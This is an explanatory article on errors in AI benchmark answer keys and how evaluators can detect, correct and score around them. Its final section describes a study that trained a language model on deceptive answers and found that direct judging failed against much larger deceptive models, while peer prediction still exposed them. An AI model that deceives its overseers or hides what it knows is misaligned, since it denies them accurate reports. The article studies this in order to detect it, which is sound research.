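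The original annotators seem to have habitually chosen the sense that WordNet lists first, which is usually the most common. The first sense accounts for 73.7% of the original labels and 68.1% of GPT-5.5's. After retraining, the systems gained 12 to 18 points on test words whose correct label was a different sense, and lost between half a point and three points on the rest. This is strong evidence that the systems had learned the annotators' habit, because they improved on the words where choosing the first sense gives the wrong answer.

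The experiment doesn't show how many of the 21.3% of changed labels were improvements. A gain of a few points is a net result, so the changes could include many new errors. GPT-5.5 may also have a consistent bias that the test annotators share. Reviewing a random sample of the changed labels would help answer both questions, but Philippov and colleagues offer only a few examples that they judged themselves.

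These scores also do not directly measure how often the retrained systems repeat wrong labels in the test. Switching from the 2022 key to the 2026 key raised ConSeC's score by 1.1 points when it was trained on the old labels and by 3.2 points when it was trained on the new ones. This suggests that the retrained system repeats fewer of the old key's errors, though part of the difference could come from GPT-5.5's role in the 2026 review.

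### How much students copy from weaker teachers

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation addresses a similar question with an AI model as the annotator. Burns and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2023, trained a strong model (the student) on labels from a weaker one (the supervisor) and found that the student could become more accurate than the supervisor. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, a GPT-4-level student closed a substantial part of the gap between the supervisor and a student trained on true labels.

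The student therefore doesn't copy every error. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several proposed explanations. The student may represent more than the supervisor can, or its training may discourage complicated patterns. Training may also stop before the student has learned the supervisor's errors, much like the early stage of the arithmetic experiment, when the model still gave the true sums.

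Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a precise account for a simple case in which the student is a linear model and the measure of error is the average squared difference from the truth. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. With A for the error the student would make even with perfect labels,

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

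student's error = A + representable part

The student learns all of the representable part of its supervisor's errors and does not learn the rest. It beats its supervisor when the unrepresentable part is larger than A. Random mistakes are mostly unrepresentable because no pattern in the input predicts them, whereas a consistent labelling habit is a pattern that a student can learn.

Supervisors with equal accuracy can therefore produce very different students. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the supervisors' average error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can represent the largest component of the supervisors' error. These results are exact for linear students but only a guide to what large language models, which are not linear, might do.

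Better students still inherit some of their supervisors' mistakes. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes a persistent gap between students with weak supervisors and models trained on true labels. It also warns that confidently wrong labels can do severe damage when the student works on unfamiliar kinds of data.

Researchers can't tell from the size of the gap how many errors the student copied. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions, its student on 80%, and the same student trained on true labels on 90%. The student's score is halfway between the other two. If it is right wherever the supervisor is right, it has copied 67% of the supervisor's errors. If it is right on only 90% of the questions the supervisor got right, it has copied 43%. To measure the copying, researchers would need to report the student's answers on the questions the supervisor got wrong.

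Such figures exist for models trained on human annotators' labels. LayoutLMv3 repeated 76% of the errors that reviewers later corrected, compared with about 61% for DeBERTa-v3 and 37% for BEM and ConSeC in the re-scoring studies. The tasks and the ways of finding errors differ too much to rank the models fairly.

Having several supervisors doesn't remove the need for true labels. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors' labels and the student's answers are the same in both, yet a given supervisor's student is better than its supervisor in one case and worse in the other. No method can tell the cases apart without some correct labels, because disagreements between supervisors reveal only how their errors differ, not errors they all share.

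## How to score a model that disagrees with the answer key

To find out whether a model or the answer key is right, an evaluator needs reviewers who have no reason to favour either. Each of the audits described so far has gaps, but an evaluator can combine their better parts into one procedure:

1. Run models from several developers on the benchmark and flag the items where their answers differ from the key.
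2. Add a random sample of the items that no model disputed.
3. Shuffle the two groups together, and hide the key and the models' identities and answers from the reviewers.
4. Decide in advance how many reviewers must agree to change a label, and what happens if they don't agree.
5. Publish the verdicts and the reasons for them, and give the corrected key a version number.

### Running the review

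A model can't flag a wrong label if it gives the same wrong answer, so the list of disputed items should come from several model families. The flagged labels still need to be checked. Land and Bikel write that a suspicious pattern of answers "identifies a review queue and not a relabeling".

The random sample is meant to find the errors that every model repeats. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains why such errors are hard to measure, using job postings sorted by an AI system. The postings it flagged by mistake are easy to count because the flagged group is small, but the ones it missed are scattered through a much larger group. A random sample of 250 postings contains only about 18 of these misses, and the precision of the whole correction depends on them.

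Reviewers should reach their own answer before they see anyone else's. Shuffling the groups also stops them from assuming that a label must be wrong because it is on the list. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes a blind check for a cybersecurity benchmark. Two rounds of AI review agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the 107 on which they disagreed. Two people then independently reviewed 90 of the 1,400 without seeing the AI's verdicts. They overturned two verdicts, both because the AI had reported a fault that wasn't there.

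The word sense project is a good example of fixing a decision rule in advance. Philippov and colleagues kept an item only if at least two of the three lexicographers agreed on a sense. All three agreed on 124 of the 363 items, and two of the three agreed on another 183. Under this rule, no lexicographer could set a label alone, which was a useful safeguard because one of them also co-wrote the paper.

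That review had two weaknesses. The software highlighted some of the candidate senses, and nobody checked a random sample of undisputed items. The instructions warned that the right sense might not be highlighted, but the researchers didn't measure whether the highlighting influenced anyone. Repeating part of the review without highlighting would show whether it did. Some disputed items also went unreviewed. A selection rule that counted any dissent among the GPT-5.5 variants would have flagged 867 items instead of 363.

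Philippov and colleagues published each reviewer's choices and reasons, so anyone can challenge a particular label. They will release corrections as a new version and leave the first unchanged. The evaluator should publish the grading software too, since it can contain errors. Li and colleagues propose withholding any firm conclusion until an audit has passed six checks of its methods and software. None of their own ten results qualified, because they had not yet implemented two of the checks.

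### Estimating the corrected score

In the earlier example of one-sided review, a model matches the key on 930 of 1,000 items. Reviewers check the 70 mismatches, side with the model on 30, and uphold the key on 40. Suppose they also check a random 93 of the 930 matches and find two wrong labels. That sample is a tenth of the matches, so it suggests about 20 wrong labels among all of them.

corrected score = 930 − 20 + 30 = 940

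The estimate of 20 is very uncertain because it is based on only two items. The 95% interval runs from 3 to 67 wrong labels, so the corrected score could be anywhere from 893 to 957. The original score of 930 falls in that range, so the review doesn't show whether the key's errors helped or hurt the model. It does show that 960, the result of one-sided review, is too high.

If reviewers had found no errors in the 93, the 930 matches could still have contained up to about 30. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n items contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n. The CyberGym audit reports a limit of 7.5% for one group of tasks, which corresponds to 40 tasks without an error. Reviewers have to check many more items to narrow the interval substantially. If they checked half of the 930 matches and found ten wrong labels, the margin of error would be about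 nine points in either direction.

The interval also depends on the 93 items being a random sample. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes such intervals from the limits that follow from the reviewed answers alone. The reviewers have confirmed 121 correct answers and 42 wrong ones, so if nothing is known about the other 837, the true score could be anywhere from 121 to 958. If the reviewers had picked the 93 items themselves, they could not justify a much narrower range.

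*SynthAVE* (2026) applies a similar calculation to AI-generated labels for e-commerce. The automated labelling and checking agreed in 88.9% of cases, and the estimated error rate in those cases was 2.37%. An expert relabelled the rest, and the paper assumes that all of the expert's labels are correct. The total error rate is then 0.889 × 2.37%, or 2.1%, which gives a label accuracy of 97.9% with an interval from 96.7% to 99.0%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it allows for no errors in the expert's labels or in a unanimous group that makes up more than a third of the labels.

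Reviewers with limited time have to divide it between disputed and undisputed items. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, use a standard result from sampling theory. To estimate an overall error rate as precisely as possible, the number of reviews in each group should be proportional to

group size × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the group's expected error rate. If 100 items are disputed and 40% of their labels are wrong, the result is 49. If the other 900 have an error rate of 2%, the result is 126. About 72% of the reviews should therefore go to the undisputed items. Concentrating on disputed items corrects more labels for the same effort, but it gives a less precise estimate of how many errors remain.

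An ordinary 95% interval is also unreliable if reviewers keep checking the result and stop when they like it. Lin and colleagues' method produces intervals that stay valid no matter when the review stops. On 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, it typically needed 603 reviews to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same guarantee.

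### Delete, relabel, accept several answers or report a range

The remedy chosen for flawed items can decide which model ranks first. The two invented models each answer 900 of the 950 sound items correctly. On the 50 wrongly labelled items, Model A gives the true answer 30 times and the key's answer 10 times, while Model B gives the true answer 5 times and the key's answer 40 times.

| Treatment of the 50 items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
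|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old labels | 91.0% | 94.0% | B |
| Delete the items | 94.7% | 94.7% | Tie |
| Relabel them | 93.0% | 90.5% | A |
| Accept the old or the new answer | 94.0% | 94.5% | B |
| Report a range | 90.0–94.0% | 90.0–94.5% | Unclear |

The range covers every possible score if either answer could be right on each of the 50 items.

Relabelling gives the models' true accuracy if the reviewers found the right answers. Deletion is better for questions too badly written to repair. But deletion makes these two models look equal, because it removes the only items on which their results differ. It also changes what the benchmark covers, so Xiao and Cai ask evaluators to report the number of items before and after deletion (*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, 2026).

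Accepting several answers is appropriate when several are correct. Vendrow and colleagues added acceptable answers by hand to reading-comprehension questions for this reason. On a wrongly labelled item, however, accepting the key's answer alongside the correct one gives credit for repeating the key's error, which keeps Model B ahead.

Philippov and colleagues also accept several answers, by grouping word senses into broader concepts and counting any sense in the right concept as correct. This raises GPT-5.5's score from 95.6% to 98.7% and SANDWiCH's from 85.2% to 93.4%, which halves the gap between them. Any lenient scoring raises scores somewhat, so the researchers measured that effect by grouping the senses at random into sets of the same sizes. On the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the benchmark, random groups raised the leading models' scores by 9 to 10 points on average and the real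 groups by 19 to 22, so about half of the improvement came from lenient grading alone.

A question with no correct answer can also stay in the benchmark with "cannot be answered" as its label. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik et al., 2025) recommends this for MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can calculate medical scores from patient notes. One question asks for a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar is low. A model should get credit for declining to answer. This is fair only if the instructions allow models to decline, so the evaluator may need to run the models again with instructions that do.

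### Repairs to policy-based benchmarks

Xiao and Cai examined nine benchmarks in which models apply written rules to particular cases, such as working out a tax bill. They separate repairs that let an evaluator re-score old answers from repairs that require new answers. Correcting a label or the grading software doesn't change the question, so the old answers remain usable. The table shows how such corrections changed three models' results.

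| Benchmark | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax (correct out of 300) | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| LegalBench tax questions (correct out of 96) | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| ConditionalQA (average score) | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

The answer key for RuleArena Tax contained errors because the program that produced it didn't apply the tax form's instruction to enter zero if a certain subtraction gives a negative number. In one case, the program gave a refund of $387 instead of a bill of $703. Correcting it changed 27 labels. Of the three models' 81 answers to those questions, 61 matched the corrected labels and only one had matched the original label.

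The labels on the LegalBench questions were right, but the grading software deleted decimal points, which turned $259,487.13 into 25,948,713. It also marked every correct answer of zero wrong. Fixing both faults moved GPT6 Luna from first to last of the three models, although their scores were close.

ConditionalQA's grader left out questions where a model gave no usable answer, so a model could raise its average by failing to answer hard questions. Counting these failures as wrong lowered Gemma's score by almost 11 points and put it behind Luna.

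Other repairs change the question. If a tax question leaves out the rates, adding them creates a new question, so models have to answer it again. They also have to answer again when a benchmark gives them part of the key as a solved step. Xiao and Cai tested this on 69 modified bankruptcy questions. Haiku answered 50 correctly when given the original intermediate amounts, 68 when given recalculated ones, and all 69 when given none.

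Some faults in an answer key have no agreed fix. PolicyGuardBench tests whether models can tell if an AI agent's actions broke a policy. Its stricter test set contains 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, and nobody has established which of the labels are wrong. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input will be marked wrong on at least 61 of the 11,545 items, so it can't score above 99.5%.

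### Does the corrected key favour the model that helped?

A model that helps correct an answer key can gain an unfair advantage even if the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels are wrong, and Models C and D both score 930 against the key. Independently of the other, each model gives the true answer on 30 of the 50 and repeats the key's error on the other 20, so each has a true score of 940.

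If reviewers see only the items where Model C's answer differs from the label, they correct the labels on the 30 that C got right, and C's score rises to 960. Model D gave the true answer on about 18 of those 30 items and the old label on the other 12, so its score rises only to 936. C now leads by 24 points, although the two models are equally accurate.

If reviewers instead check every item where either model disagrees with the key, they correct 42 labels and both models score 948, which removes the unfair lead. Both scores are still eight points too high because both models match the other eight wrong labels. Reviewers could find those errors only by sampling items where both models agree with the key.

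Philippov and colleagues reply to this objection that their lexicographers didn't know which senses the models preferred, and that other developers' models also gained from the corrections. These are good reasons to doubt that the new key mainly reflects GPT-5.5's preferences.

The researchers acknowledge that their results don't rule out an advantage for language models as a group. Gains by other developers' models are weaker evidence than they seem because these models make similar choices. On the 307 items, the three leading models agreed with one another much more (kappa of 0.79) than with the lexicographers (0.55).

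The risk is greater when a model writes the new labels. The original MedCalc-Bench labels came partly from GPT-4. Ye and colleagues had five copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each answer without seeing the old label, and usually required four to agree. They acknowledge that copies of one model may misread a scoring rule in the same way.

Physicians then answered 50 of the most disputed questions, mostly without seeing either label. Their answers agreed with the new label 37 times and with the old one 10 times. This is good evidence that the new labels are better on disputed questions, but 13 of the 50 new labels differed from the physician's answer, and only one physician reviewed each question. The leading models scored 16 to 23 points higher with the curated labels, but some of that increase could come from mistakes the models share with Gemini.

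Ye and colleagues also trained two copies of a small model, one on the old labels and one on the new. The copy trained on the new labels matched the physicians' answers 51.9% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the other. This adds only limited support for the new labels, because the test used the same 50 questions, on which the new labels were already closer to the physicians' answers.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by excluding from the ranking any model that wrote labels. The evaluator can also repeat the item selection, leaving out one developer's models each time. If a model's rank depends on whether its own family helped choose the items, the ranking isn't reliable.

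### Leaving the key unchanged

Some evaluators may prefer never to correct a key. If the key stays the same, this year's scores and last year's come from the same test, and nobody can adjust the labels to suit a particular model. Corrections can also introduce new mistakes.

Keeping the answer key unchanged doesn't make scores comparable as measures of accuracy, because one model can outscore another just by repeating more of the key's errors. This matters most when the leading models are only a point or two apart. Uncorrected errors also carry over into new benchmarks, as GSM8K's did.

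Keeping both the old and new answer keys avoids most of this conflict. An evaluator who has saved a model's answers can score them against the old key to compare the model with earlier ones, and against the new key to estimate its accuracy better. The old key is also needed to test whether a model repeats the key's wrong labels. Xiao and Cai note that missing outputs can make re-scoring impossible, so evaluators should save every answer, not just the total score.

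Anyone who publishes a score should say which version of the answer key they used. Ye and colleagues were finishing their paper when MedCalc-Bench's makers released two updates, but kept to the original version so that their results could be compared with earlier work. When Anthropic published its models' scores on the benchmark in January 2026, Ye and colleagues had to run their own tests to work out that the company had probably used the original labels.

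### What to report beside the score

All the figures needed here are in the earlier example of 1,000 items. The ranges below account for the uncertainty from finding two wrong labels in 93 matches, but not for possible mistakes by the reviewers.

| Figure | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Score against the old key | 93.0% | Known exactly |
| Corrected score | 94.0% | 89.3–95.7% |
| Label accuracy of the old key | 95.0% | 90.3–96.7% |
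| Match rate on wrong labels | 40% | 9–69% |
| Accuracy on sound items | 95.8% | 95.6–95.9% |

Accuracy on sound items is by far the most certain of the estimates. Each additional wrong label among the matches removes one correct answer and one sound item, so the percentage hardly changes. An evaluator who can review only a few items can therefore report this figure with some confidence.

The match rate on wrong labels is much less certain, and 93 reviews are too few to tell whether a model rarely or usually repeats the key's errors. Evaluators should report the counts behind this rate and the rates for other models on the same items. A rate of 40% might be normal on a benchmark with tempting wrong answers, but would be a reason to investigate if similar models matched only 10%.

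## Evaluation where experts cannot settle the answer

A blind review with a fixed decision rule works when enough experts can agree on the right answer. When they can't, an evaluator needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. The experts may need more time or information, the question may have several defensible answers, or the model's answer may rest on information that no available expert has.

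Extra information sometimes ends the dispute. One item in the word sense benchmark asks what "study" means in "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth." That sentence alone doesn't show whether it means an investigation or a written report. The next sentence mentions "the report", and all three lexicographers, who could see it, chose the written report. Similarly, a specialist who spends several more days on a hard mathematics problem may find an error that a quick review missed.

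More time doesn't help experts if the right answer is missing from the options. One sentence wished that political leaders were "mute", but the only sense WordNet offered was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness, and all three lexicographers declined to choose it. At least one of them declined to answer on 77 of the 363 items they reviewed, usually because no listed sense fitted. Items without a correct option are flawed, and an evaluator should repair or remove them.

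### When careful experts still disagree

The lexicographers often disagreed even when the sentence was clear and the options were adequate. Philippov and colleagues report that all three agreed on 35.5% of the 363 items, with a kappa of 0.537. These items were under review because models' answers had differed from the old key, so they are much harder than the rest of the benchmark.

Many of the disputes were about fine distinctions. For "says" in "says Ray White", two lexicographers chose the sense of uttering aloud, while the third chose stating an opinion. One of them pointed out that White might have written the words. The text doesn't show whether he spoke or wrote them, and the difference wouldn't matter to most readers.

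When Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet's senses into broader concepts, three-way agreement among the lexicographers' existing answers rose to 63.1% and kappa to 0.740. The merger raised kappa by 0.203, while random groups of the same sizes raised it by only 0.093 on average. The size of the improvement depends on the grouping. The researchers' own company had developed the one they used, and three groupings from other sources gave kappas between 0.575 and 0.683.

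The researchers then compared the lexicographers with three leading AI models on the 307 items kept in the benchmark. With the broader senses, average kappa was 0.805 between two lexicographers, 0.812 between a lexicographer and a model, and 0.932 between two models.

The last figure does not by itself show that the models are more reliable than the experts. If the models agreed with one another because they were all right, they should also agree with each lexicographer more often than the lexicographers agree among themselves. Chance agreement is tiny here, so the kappas are close to plain percentages. If the lexicographers' mistakes were independent, their 80.5% agreement would mean that each was right about 90% of the time. Models that were always right would then agree with each lexicographer about 90% of the time, but the actual figure is 81%.

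The models also appear to share errors. Each model matched the lexicographers' majority on about 87% of the 307 items, so two models can both have matched it on at most 87%. Since two models agreed with each other on about 93%, they must have given the same non-matching answer on at least 6% of the items, which is nearly half of each model's apparent errors.

Philippov and colleagues attribute the models' high agreement to shared biases from training on overlapping text. For example, at the level of fine senses, all three models took "negotiation" in "negotiation text" to mean a discussion, while all three lexicographers took it to mean the activity of negotiating. The lexicographers could also share a mistake, so the models might be right on some of these items. The lexicographers' agreement on the 307 items is also somewhat inflated, because the benchmark excludes items on which no two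 of them chose the same sense.

### Scoring against a range of human answers

If several answers are defensible, an evaluator can keep all of them. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that researchers should stop treating every disagreement between annotators as noise. She separates errors, such as lapses of attention, from "human label variation", where people give their best judgement and more than one answer is plausible. A majority vote makes less sense for deciding whether a comment is toxic than for deciding whether a picture contains a bird, because it hides how many people saw the comment differently.

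Plank recommends publishing each annotator's labels and scoring models against the whole distribution of answers. One common measure is cross-entropy:

cross-entropy = −Σ p ln q

Here p is the share of people who chose an answer, q is the probability the model gives it, and the sum runs over all the answers. Lower results are better, and the result is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares. Subtracting this lowest value gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

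In one of Plank's examples, someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent." Suppose 60 of 100 people take the reply to mean no and 40 take it to mean yes. The table shows scores for three invented models.

| Model | Probability of "no" | Point under a majority key | Cross-entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| B | 99% | 1 | 1.85 | 1.18 |
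| C | 40% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

Under an ordinary answer key, A and B get the same score and C comes last. Under cross-entropy, B comes last by a wide margin because it gives almost no probability to a reading that 40 people found natural. C favors the answer the key marks wrong, but its probabilities reflect the disagreement among people fairly well.

This method rewards a model for predicting people's answers, so it is appropriate only when those answers are what the evaluator wants to measure. If the question had a factual answer and the 40 people were mistaken, B would be the best of the three models but would score worst. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from genuine variation is an open problem. Written reasons help because a reviewer can see whether an annotator misread the question or had a defensible interpretation.

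A good estimate of the distribution needs many annotators per item, as with Bayes error. Philippov and colleagues kept a single label per item because they wanted to rank models, but they also published the individual choices, which can be used to compute a rough version of a softer score.

### Checking whether a model contradicts itself

When a model may know more than the experts, their answers are not a safe standard, whether an evaluator uses the majority answer or the whole distribution of answers. But people can often tell that two answers conflict without knowing which is right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this idea to test Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human.

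The chess engine Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board can't change who should win. Fluri and colleagues compared Leela's ratings of such equivalent boards for 200,000 generated positions. The ratings differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When they swapped the two players' positions in 400,000 boards from a database of games, the ratings differed by more than 0.05 in only 0.4% of cases.

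Each contradiction proves that at least one of Leela's ratings is wrong, though not which one. The method assumes only that the questions are related in the way the rule requires. However, passing the check proves very little, because wrong answers can be consistent. For example, a forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance never contradicts itself about whether an event will happen.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They gave language models questions about future events and measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). They compared these scores with the size of each forecaster's contradictions on ten kinds of consistency check.

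Some checks tracked forecasting accuracy much better than others. One check requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both A and B. Larger violations correlated with worse Brier scores, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. Another check requires the probabilities that an event will and won't happen to add up to 1. Its correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters with smaller violations tended to be less accurate.

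Paleka and colleagues also adjusted one model's forecasts to remove contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. Training a model to pass such checks could therefore make the checks less informative without improving the model's judgement.

Two models can also be consistently wrong in the same way. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, paired claims with their opposites. One pair contains the true claim that 61 is less than 72 and the false claim that it is more. A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself. If it accepts only the false one, its answers are consistent, so checking for contradictions cannot distinguish them from correct answers.

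In one example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false. Both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of these, both also accept the true claim, so an evaluator can tell that they share an error without knowing which claim is true. In the other four, both reject the true claim, and the evaluator sees only two consistent models that agree.

Gorbett and colleagues then tested 15 open models. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that 8% to 37% of what a typical pair jointly accepted was false on three data sets. From contradictions alone, they could prove only that at least 2% to 11% was false. Without labels or further assumptions, no consistency check of this kind can reveal the rest.

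### Proofs and later events

In mathematics, software can do much of the expert's work. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, however long or unfamiliar the argument. If a model supplies a valid proof that the answer key is wrong, the evaluator can correct the label even if no available mathematician could have found the proof.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question, because the proof checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers can't go below zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A careless translation of a question about ordinary subtraction may produce a statement that is true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic, such as "a − b is never negative." Comparing the statement with the question is usually far easier than checking the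 whole proof.

A valid proof shows that the answer is true, but the model could have memorised the proof instead of working it out. Proofs also can't settle most questions about law, medicine or the meaning of words, where nobody can state all the relevant assumptions formally.

If a model forecasts an event before it happens, the outcome can't have been in its training data, and experts don't have to decide whether the forecast was right. Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. Testing models on older events is riskier because the outcomes may be in their training data. A model with more recent training data can also have an advantage unrelated to forecasting skill.

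Even these answer keys can contain errors. Paleka and colleagues used an AI search service to determine the outcomes of the news questions and estimated that fewer than 5% of the resulting labels were wrong. Errors at that rate could matter when two forecasters' scores are close.

Luck also makes close comparisons difficult. Suppose every event in a test has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The first will have a better Brier score on average, but only by 0.01. On a single question, the first forecaster's score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. An evaluator would need about 320 independent questions for the expected gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

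Outcomes can also take years. Paleka and colleagues wrote 900 questions that resolve by 2028 and built 3,000 consistency checks from them to give evaluators something to measure in the meantime. Some outcomes never become known. Fluri and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a defendant would commit another crime. If the court jails the defendant, nobody finds out whether they would have committed one if released.

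### Inferring accuracy from agreement

Latent-class models are statistical methods that estimate how accurate several judges, human or AI, are without an answer key. They treat the true answer as hidden and find the error rates that best explain the judges' pattern of agreement.

Take three judges who answer yes-or-no questions, and suppose that all three are equally accurate, are equally likely to be wrong about a true yes and a true no, and make independent mistakes. If each is right a share a of the time, two of them agree a share A of the time:

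A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If every pair of judges agrees on 82% of the questions, the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. It also gives 10%, because judges who were wrong 90% of the time would agree just as often. The method must therefore assume that the judges do better than chance.

The calculation is wrong if the judges share errors. Suppose all three judges have the same misconception about a tenth of the questions and give the same wrong answer to each. On the rest, each judge is still right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

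| | Independent mistakes only | With the shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| Agreement between two judges | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 90.0% | 91.1% |

The judges have become nine points less accurate, but the method's estimate of their accuracy has risen. The earlier method for certifying superhuman classifiers can also count a shared error as accuracy.

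Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured the effect of correlated mistakes when one model judges the same item repeatedly. Seven open models judged whether answers to reasoning problems agreed with reference answers. Each model judged each item ten times, and the study collected 52,500 judgements in total. The seven models, three prompts and two sets of items gave 42 settings, and human labels were available for comparison.

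A model that misjudged an item once tended to misjudge it again, but a standard latent-class analysis treats the ten judgements as independent once the true answer is fixed. On the easier set of items, ten judgements contained only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The standard analysis underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 settings, and its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate never contained the value calculated from the human labels.

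Zhang and Martinez added a parameter for the correlation between repeated judgements. On the easier set, the new intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value from human labels about 90% of the time, but were about twelve times wider. The method still failed when a model was no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. In simulations with very strong correlation, it removed only a small part of the bias.

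In settings where the models did better than chance, providing true labels for 10% of the items reduced the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 12.2 to 2.7 percentage points. The researchers had chosen the labelled items to match the true proportion of correct answers, so a random sample would probably help less. The labels didn't help the method tell which individual answers were right. An evaluator could therefore use a small set of reliable labels to estimate an overall error rate, but not to correct the rest of an answer key.

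### When different models share the same errors

Using different models instead of repeating one seems like an obvious solution, but it may not add much independent information. Kohli calculated the effective number of independent votes from k judges as

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For the panel of nine models described earlier, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would provide only about 2.6 independent votes.

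All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 test items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models gave a unanimous verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, compared with about 0.02% if errors had been independent.

Changing how the votes were combined didn't solve the problem. A simple majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the latent-class method of Dawid and Skene on 70.7%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, but people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, though, the nine models provided only 2.67 effective votes.

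*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for a different panel, where ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would. Choosing models from different developers may help less than expected. When Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgements from their internal activity, errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). However, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and a second way of reading the models' activity showed no reduction.

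An evaluator can't determine models' accuracy from their agreement without assuming something about how their errors are related. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that the Dawid–Skene approach fails without such an assumption, and the evaluator can find only a range of possible accuracies. To narrow the range, they need some true labels or a good reason to believe that the errors are independent.

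### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction also works without an answer key. It scores an answer by how much it helps someone predict what others will answer, rather than simply rewarding agreement. Economists developed the idea to encourage honest reports when nobody can check them. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it for language models.

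A separate model, called the expert, first estimates the probability that one participant will give a particular answer. It then reads another participant's answer and makes a new estimate. The second participant's score is

score = ln(probability after reading) − ln(probability before reading)

If the probability the expert assigns to the first participant's answer rises from 25% to 50%, the score is ln 2, or 0.69. If it falls from 25% to 20%, the score is −0.22. The expert doesn't need the right answer, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

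Honest reporting is provably an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The basic proof assumes that all participants and experts have the same prior beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues show that honesty remains approximately optimal when these beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts drawn from the same population.

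Researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, hiding the known answers until the final check. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, with a 0.135-billion-parameter model as the expert. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than rewards from a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

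In a separate test of whether scores could identify deceptive models, direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the judge's size. This is good evidence that peer prediction can discourage a model from hiding what it knows.

But a model can honestly report a false belief. Suppose five models answer a question with two options. Four share a misconception and answer B, and the fifth correctly answers A. Before reading anything, the expert gives each option a 50% chance. After reading one model's answer, it gives an 80% chance that another model will choose the same option. Each model's score is its average over the other four.

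The correct model scores ln(0.2 / 0.5), or −0.92, because all four others chose B. Each mistaken model predicts three answers well and one badly, for an average of 0.12, so the only model with the right answer gets the lowest score. It might score higher if it could explain the misconception, since that would help the expert predict the others' mistakes, but here it can only give an answer.

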